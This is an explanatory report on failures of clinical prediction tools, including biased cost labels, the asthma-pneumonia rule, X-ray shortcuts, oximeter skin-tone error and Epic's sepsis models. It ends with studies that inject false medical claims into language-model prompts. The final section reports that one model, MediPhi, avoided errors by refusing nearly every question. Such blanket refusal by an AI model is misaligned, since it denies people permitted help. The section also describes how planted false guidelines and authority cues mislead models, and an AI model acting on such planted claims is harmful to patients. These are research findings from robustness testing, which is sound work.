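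The label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. This was convenient because insurers record every bill, and sicker people usually cost more to treat. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

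Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees several specialists and has bills of $12,000. The other can't get time off work, sees only a family doctor and has bills of $7,000. A model that uses predicted cost to rank patients by need will put the first patient higher, even if it predicts both bills perfectly.

The audit found this pattern on a large scale. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The software did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the problem. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, a developer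 who tested it only on those predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

To estimate how many places were affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is an upper estimate of what a better tool could achieve, because the simulation uses each patient's actual health in the year the tool is meant to predict.

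A fairer guide is what happened when the researchers trained three new models and changed only the label:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

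Predicting illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. The right label therefore depends on the programme's purpose, which someone has to decide before training starts.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted costs cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes plans to build the new label into the product but does not report whether the maker carried them out.

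Later work has tried to find such faults before a tool reaches patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the same problem. With data from 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels. A hospital could collect a sample that small, but the method only chose between labels people had already thought of, in a case where the answer was known. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues for a simpler check. Before using the tool, the developer and the hospital should have asked what a prediction of cost measures, and for whom, and compared scores with clinical records in each group. That would probably have been enough to find the fault here, since Obermeyer and colleagues found it in essentially the same way.

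### The pneumonia model and asthma

Even an outcome as unambiguous as death can be misleading, because it depends partly on the care the patient received. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the project's models, a set of readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

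The rule was true of the data. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to stay.

Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die after intensive care, 11% of other patients die, and 20% of patients with asthma would die if they were sent home. The data contain the 5% and the 11%, but very little about the 20%, because doctors rarely sent patients with asthma home. The model correctly estimates the risk of death under usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care.

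An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the mistake, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. The model scored better for having learned the rule. In his lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that such a model would be good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Presumably an insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care, which is what the model predicts.

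The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which are hard to inspect. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma but had no good way to find similar patterns. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get more intensive treatment and so look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but was easy to correct.

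Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data from 14,199 of the project's patients to train a newer type of model, which shows the effect of each factor as a graph that an expert can read and edit. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression, so on this dataset doctors could have seen how the model worked without giving up accuracy. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause as for asthma but had not confirmed it.

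An expert can remove asthma from such a model or redraw the graph for asthma. Removing it gives a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as a similar patient without it, which is still too low if asthma raises the true risk. The correct value has to come from medical knowledge or another study.

The same problem can continue after a tool goes into use. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients while ranking their risks well. If doctors withhold an aggressive treatment from people with a poor forecast, those people do worse and the forecast looks right. In an audit, predictions may therefore match outcomes partly because doctors acted on them. Label leakage in some sepsis models is similar, because doctors' decisions also get into the data.

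### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Technicians often place a small metal letter in the corner of a chest X-ray to mark left or right, and its style varies between hospitals. Contrast and sharpness also vary between scanners, and hospitals tend to use portable scanners for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. If any of these features is more common in images of ill patients, an image classifier can use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

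Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, studied 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Because of this difference, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined images. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images.

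A pneumonia model trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana, the third system. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 1% of the images there showed pneumonia. Patients and diagnostic habits may also have differed there.

A further experiment provides the best evidence that the model used a shortcut. When the researchers chose training images so that pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and the NIH, the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the two training hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better on images from those two hospitals but no better on images from Indiana.

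A radiologist would find this hard to notice, because a model that relies on the hospital or scanner gives correct answers as long as the pattern holds. It fails when the hospital buys a new machine or starts using portable scanners for healthier patients. Developers have not solved the problem. The collapsed-lung classifier in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) had a similar fault, as it apparently focused on the upper right lung.

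### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

The error can also lie in the measuring device. A pulse oximeter measures how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs. The ratio between the two depends on how much oxygen the blood carries, so the device can convert it to an oxygen percentage. Manufacturers work out the conversion by testing volunteers. If most of the volunteers have light skin, the conversion may be less accurate for people with darker skin.

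In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in hospital patients. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports their main finding that when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen. A doctor who trusts a reading of 92% might send home a patient who needs oxygen.

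Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, so in their 2026 study of home oximeters, Martin and colleagues measured the colour of each patient's hand with a light meter. They found errors in the same direction. They also found that false alarms became less common as skin became darker, so a single cut-off sends more lighter-skinned patients to hospital unnecessarily. All the patients were on ventilators, so the exact error rates may not apply to people using the devices at home.

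An oximeter's error then passes into other tools that use its reading. If the man with the chest infection had dark skin and the oximeter showed 95% instead of his true 93%, he would lose one point on NEWS. His total would be five, the lowest score that triggers a warning, so losing one more point would prevent it.

The error can also get into training data. Sleep clinics often judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night, partly by how far the oxygen reading falls. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Researchers identified breathing events from patients' airflow, then checked how many still counted when a fall in the oxygen reading was required. Roughly 20% fewer of these events counted in Black participants than in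 white ones. A model trained on such diagnoses would underestimate the illness in Black patients, and it could look accurate if its developers tested it against diagnoses made the same way.

Better hardware may solve much of this. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) link the bias to the light sources in ordinary oximeters, which emit a range of wavelengths. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of those wavelengths more than others, which changes the mix that reaches the sensor. Lasers emit almost a single wavelength. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025), a laser prototype showed almost no difference between people with dark and light skin, while ordinary oximeters showed a gap that grew as blood oxygen fell. The prototype did not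 yet have FDA approval for clinical use.

Manufacturers are also improving ordinary sensors. In July 2026, FDA cleared a new Philips sensor that the company says has a typical error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). A single average does not show whether the error is the same in each group. FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends how manufacturers should test their devices because of concerns about skin pigmentation. Its recommendations are not binding, and many older oximeters will remain in use.

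### From a wrong score to a patient's care

Audits are the best way to find errors like these, which show up only across many patients. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a model's accuracy across a population. A doctor at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have looked carefully at every score on her list without suspecting that her Black patients' scores were too low.

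Audits are much less useful for finding out whether anyone acted on the error. In the oximeter studies, for example, researchers can detect a false reading only if the patient also had an arterial blood test, which means the patient's doctor had the correct figure too. The comparison leaves out the patients in most danger, whose doctors saw a reassuring reading and didn't order the test. In the study by Martin and colleagues, staff did not use the test devices' readings for treatment.

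Obermeyer and colleagues also knew which patients had joined the hospital's programme, so they could measure how far doctors corrected the score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each level of score. So the doctors, who could see more of each patient's record than the score used, corrected only a small part of the bias.

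Deference is only one possible explanation for that. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended and whether they had been continuously insured, and some patients may have turned down the offer. The records don't show whether a doctor trusted the score, disagreed with it or never looked at it. To tell these apart, researchers have to deliberately give clinicians biased advice and watch what they do.

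## Validation studies: a sepsis predictor that relied on doctors' own orders

Hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction tool before independent researchers had properly tested it. Researchers then ran external validations, which compare a tool's scores with the outcomes of patients whose data its developers hadn't used. The first version predicted sepsis poorly, partly because its scores depended on decisions doctors had already made.

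In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. The early signs are vague, so doctors can struggle to tell who can go home with antibiotics and who needs intensive care. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. A warning a few hours before the doctor notices anything could therefore save lives.

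Epic released the first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which gives each item in the patient's record, including antibiotics, a fixed weight and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and can alert staff when it reaches a threshold, which Epic suggested setting between 5 and 8.

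### Why most of the alerts were false

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the Epic model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Its PPV was only 12%.

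These figures are easier to understand for 1,000 patients, of whom 7%, or 70, develop sepsis:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, about 13%. (The study's figure is slightly lower because its exact sepsis rate was 6.6%.) Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 13 to one, so false alarms for 17% of them far outnumber the correct alerts. For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 97.5%.

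An alert is most useful when the doctor would otherwise have been late. The study defined antibiotics as timely if patients got them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, and Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of those did get them. That leaves roughly 680 patients whom the model missed and who did not get timely antibiotics, so the model flagged only about a fifth of the patients who most needed an alert.

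Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. This is true, but it doesn't explain the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would also have made the model miss more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. In its statement, reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a benefit, but staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one.

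### Billing codes and the meaning of sepsis

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from defining sepsis differently. Epic trained its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objects to both choices because hospitals and departments bill differently and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, Epic's label would usually have recorded the patient as free of it, which is a training fault.

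The Michigan team used official surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes to identify sepsis, but counted the codes only if the patient also had a failing organ and either abnormal vital signs or abnormal blood results. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

The definition of sepsis can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues later tested Epic's second model against three standard definitions, using the same scores from the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. A similar effect could account for part of the gap in 2021. Michigan's definition is still better for judging the tool than one based on billing, because a nurse needs to know which patients are ill.

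### How label leakage works

Suppose a woman is recovering from bowel surgery and has a score of 3. At 10:00 her doctor thinks she looks unwell and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, which tests for bacteria. At 10:20 the model recalculates her score. Her record now includes the antibiotic order, so the score rises to 8 and an alert appears. At 11:00 her kidney results come back, and she meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

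The doctor acted 20 minutes before the alert, but an ordinary validation study counts the alert as a success because it came 40 minutes before the patient met the criteria. The model has learned that patients whose doctors suspect sepsis often have it, which is accurate but of little use to the doctor.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers took the highest score from each stay and repeated the analysis with three different cut-off times:

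| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The last row is the most relevant to a doctor who hasn't yet thought of sepsis. Its AUROC is slightly worse than guessing. Its PPV of 5% is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so staff could have picked patients at random and done about as well.

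Label leakage doesn't explain the whole decline. Sepsis is also harder to predict earlier on, when the record contains less information. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. It used none of the doctors' orders, so it couldn't have relied on their suspicions. Its AUROC still fell from 0.60 to 0.51, more than half as much as that of Epic's model, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference between the two falls is the best evidence that Epic's model relied on doctors' suspicions.

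The cut-off method may also have made Epic's model look a little worse than it was. A patient with sepsis whose doctor acts within an hour has only three or four scores, while a patient without sepsis who stays for days has hundreds, any of which might be high by chance.

Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that the data encode clinicians' suspicions "perhaps unintentionally", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A doctor who orders antibiotics on a weak hunch and then sees the score jump may take the rise as a second opinion, even though her own order caused it. If her hunch was wrong, deferring to the score would make her more confident in a mistake.

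### Evidence that the alerts helped

Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues by citing results from patient care. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that published studies had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use.

The figure for antibiotics matches that in a randomised study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, described in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Between August and December 2019, the model ran on all patients in one emergency department, but staff saw its alerts only for patients randomly assigned to the alert group. Among the 598 patients analysed, those in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of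 hospital (24.1 days against 22.5).

This is the strongest evidence for the model, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much in other ways. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, said that the Michigan researchers had asked how well the model performs, but that it is more useful to ask whether a physician performs better with it.

The results from Michigan and Cleveland are compatible because an alert that gives a doctor no new information can still speed up treatment, for example by reminding a busy doctor to finish an order or prompting a pharmacist to prepare the drug. At MetroHealth the alerts also went to pharmacists, who appreciated them more than any other staff did. But the study was small and took place in a single emergency department, where most patients have only just arrived. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the same model that found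 no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) found that the alerts were associated with 44% lower odds of death at Prisma Health in South Carolina. Epic had earlier cited a study there of about 11,500 patients, with a 4% reduction in mortality. Both figures could describe the same result. For example, if the death rate fell from 10% to 6%, that would be a drop of four percentage points and a 43% reduction in the odds of death. Either way, the alerts may not have caused the reduction, because hospitals that introduce them often train staff and change other parts of sepsis care at the same time.

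A hospital without this model would probably use a simpler warning system. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the company's own analysis found the model identified about 10% more septic patients in time than an older checklist based on signs of inflammation. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review that pooled 18 studies of mortality, links sepsis alerts in general to a 19% lower risk of death. If the alerts caused that reduction, some of the benefit may come from having any alert at all.

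### What the second version fixed

Epic released a second model in 2022. It uses many decision trees instead of fixed weights, and Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

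Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Singh and Tarabichi were both among the researchers. To compare the sites, the team found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
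|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the doctor's first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second row suggests that Epic has largely fixed the old model's worst fault. The AUROC hardly falls when the researchers leave out scores from after the doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe an infection is). The new model's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria.

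Dutta and colleagues' results are less reassuring. Their hospitals ran the new model without showing anyone the scores, so the alerts couldn't influence the doctors. Excluding scores from after a culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3. But excluding scores from after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions, although the earlier cut-off also makes the task harder.

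The label also still depends on doctors' orders. As these studies apply Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if somebody orders a culture and antibiotics. The studies therefore miss any sepsis that nobody treated, much as the billing codes did. An alert could also help its own prediction count as correct by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the hospitals switched models.

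The study also excluded some of the sickest arrivals, those who developed sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count result, because the new model can't score patients reliably that early without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model's 60% sensitivity there falls to about 42% when those cases are counted, though doctors may have recognised many of them without its help.

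Most alerts are also still false. A hospital would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. The AUROC can hide this problem, partly because many emergency patients are easy to rank. A young man with a sprained ankle will almost always score below someone with sepsis. Two-thirds of the encounters in Dutta and colleagues' study were emergency visits that didn't lead to admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, not 0.89.

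Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much a model's measured accuracy depends on how its scores are counted. They tested the new model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. When they used one score per stay, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86. For a patient with sepsis, that was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, so any false alarms earlier in the stay were not counted. When they judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62. There were 24 false alerts for every true one.

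Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after each one. At Tufts, simulating this lowered the AUROC to 0.53. If a nurse correctly dismisses an alert at 09:00 and the patient gets worse at 14:00, the system can't send another until 17:00. But leaving every alert on would probably cause alarm fatigue, and the burden is heavier where a hospital requires nurses to act on every alert.

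### Different hospitals and a pandemic

The thresholds in the table show distribution shift between hospitals. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, and Michigan needed 14. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60%, and its staff could not have seen this from the alerts. Local retraining did not remove the difference.

Wong, Currey and colleagues think differences between patients explain much of the variation in performance. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, where patients have more complicated illnesses and often develop sepsis later in their stay. Emory and MetroHealth saw more people who arrived with sepsis, which is easier to predict. The first model's performance also varied across nine hospitals, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*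 describes an analysis of more than 800,000 encounters that looked for the reasons.

A hospital's mix of patients can also change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the first model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

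Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. But the total number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show that the model got worse, and many of the alerts may have correctly identified very ill people. Even those alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections.

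### Why accurate predictions can still do harm

None of these validation studies measured whether patients did better because of the second model. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study, tried to measure this for an Epic sepsis model at one healthcare system. Clinicians there began to see the model's scores in August 2024. The researchers used 86,884 earlier encounters to estimate how the 14,254 patients treated after that would have fared without the model. They expected 1.82% of these patients to die in hospital, but 1.21% did. Long stays were also less common than expected, and antibiotic use was lower.

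The model may well have helped, but the improvement looks too large for it to be the only cause, and other changes in the patients or their care probably contributed. There were about 87 fewer deaths than expected, a drop of a third. If roughly one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, the alerts alone would have had to prevent nearly every death among patients with sepsis. The new period also ended on 26 December, before the worst of the winter.

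Some researchers would look at the AUROC after a tool goes into use, and take a high figure as a sign that it is working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, who proved that a harmful model can still rank patients well, explain why this is unsafe. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer, because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will live for six months, and treats only those with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse forecast, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a formal proof, but a few invented numbers show the effect:

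| | Alive at six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | Alive when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 (treated) |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 (untreated) |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the model looks better than before.

A sepsis alert usually leads to more treatment for patients with high scores, so using the tool can instead lower its AUROC. If the alerts bring early antibiotics to patients who would otherwise have become septic, some of them never meet the criteria for sepsis. Their high scores then count as false alarms, and the AUROC falls even though the tool has helped. But the AUROC would also fall if staff paid less attention to patients with low scores and more of those patients became septic.

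A benefit of this kind is unlikely to change how the poor results at Michigan in 2021 should be interpreted, although van Amsterdam and colleagues suggested in a 2023 draft of their paper that it might. According to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 study left out the hospital stays in which the model could send alerts, so the alerts had little chance to affect the outcomes it measured.

The same argument applies to calibration, which measures whether predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. If doctors use a forecast to treat people successfully, fewer of those people have the outcome and the forecast becomes too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that stays perfectly calibrated after doctors start using it has changed nothing that matters to patients. Their proofs cover a simple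 case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so they show what can happen but not how often.

They prefer a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the tool and compares outcomes for their patients with outcomes for patients whose clinicians don't have it. The MetroHealth study came close, but it randomised patients instead of clinicians. It tested the first model, which Epic has since replaced, on 598 people.

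## Tests that feed AI models false medical information

Epic's sepsis models calculate a score from set fields in the record. A large language model can also read the notes, so a single false sentence may change its advice. Researchers measure how often this happens by changing one thing in a realistic case and comparing the model's answers. They know exactly what is false because they added it, whereas they can rarely be this certain with incident reports or audits. But no clinician or patient takes part, so these tests can't show how often anyone would act on the wrong answer.

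Suppose a man has had bleeding from an inflamed esophagus, and his discharge note correctly tells him which drug to take and when to come back. A researcher adds a line advising him to drink cold milk to soothe his symptoms. A model that reads the note might flag this advice as wrong, repeat it in a summary, or add to it by suggesting how much milk to drink. If the model doesn't flag the advice, the man may stay at home drinking milk when he needs treatment for bleeding.

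### False advice in discharge notes

The cold milk example comes from a study that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They tested 20 models on three kinds of text. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes how two doctors added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes, and how doctors picked 140 health myths from more than 760 social-media posts. For the third kind, doctors wrote 300 short cases. The neutral prompt asked the model to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information.

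AI models accepted the false medical information in 50,108 of 158,000 neutral prompts (31.7%), according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social-media myths. In *Don't Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You*, Bunch (2026) reports that more than half of the models accepted advice to "avoid citrus before lab tests" and to dissolve a laxative in hot water to "activate" it.

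In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, study co-leader Eyal Klang concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The difference in results between notes and myths can't establish this, because the two contained different false claims as well as being written differently. Many web pages debunk popular myths, but few discuss citrus fruit and blood tests. A single false line is also easier to miss in a long note full of sound advice than in a short post.

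A second part of the study is more informative because it kept the claim the same and changed only the argument for it. When the prompt added that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell to 11.9%. Acceptance rose with two other additions, which Dennstädt describes in *Medical False Statements*: one said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim, and the other warned that ignoring it could have serious medical consequences.

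The models varied so much that the 31.7% average is a poor guide to any particular product. GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a much smaller model from 2025, accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged above 45%, and most of those with more than 30 billion stayed below 25%. Models trained further on medical text generally did worse than general-purpose ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false statements only because it refused to answer almost every question.

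### Invented tests and signs

In an earlier study, from 2025, the Mount Sinai group wrote 300 cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign". HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reports that six models made up an explanation for the detail in 50% to 82% of cases. The average was 65.9%, according to Respan's *Clinical AI hallucination*, and changing how random the models' answers were did not help.

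Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 built on the invented detail in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. In the later study, where the prompt asked the model to look for errors, GPT-4o did best of the 20 models. A model's result therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and clinicians who want a diagnosis or a summary don't usually ask the tool to look for false information as well.

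These invented terms make the test unambiguous because any answer that explains them is wrong. But they don't closely resemble the input errors in real records, which mostly involve real tests and drugs.

### What makes a false claim convincing

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested the effect of a false claim more directly. They checked which of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions each model answered correctly, then asked the questions again, each with one added sentence supporting a wrong answer. In one example, a model switched from the right treatment for a melanoma to the wrong one after it was given a false guideline threshold. Across 11 combinations of model and setting, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models changed 51.5% of the answers they had first got right.

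More capable models were not always harder to mislead, and giving a model more time to reason had mixed effects:

| Model (2026) | Reasoning setting | Accuracy on the original questions | Correct answers lost after one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 74.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 81.3% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 83.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 83.5% | 65.0% |
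| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 71.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Medium | 77.6% | 54.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved like GPT-5.4, losing 42.6% of its correct answers at the low setting and 39.9% at the medium one.

The researchers also varied who seemed to be making the claim. The models lost 18.5% of their correct answers when a patient made it, 65.2% when it appeared as a plain statement, and 69.5% when it came from a guideline or discharge note. Attributing the claim to an official source therefore lowered accuracy only slightly more than stating it plainly. This matters for medical records, because doctors and AI scribes often shorten "the patient says she is allergic to penicillin" to "allergic to penicillin", which turns a patient's claim into a plain statement.

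False rules reduced accuracy the most. The models lost 64.1% of their correct answers when given made-up exceptions, such as a reason not to give a standard drug, and 20.9% when given irrelevant but striking details.

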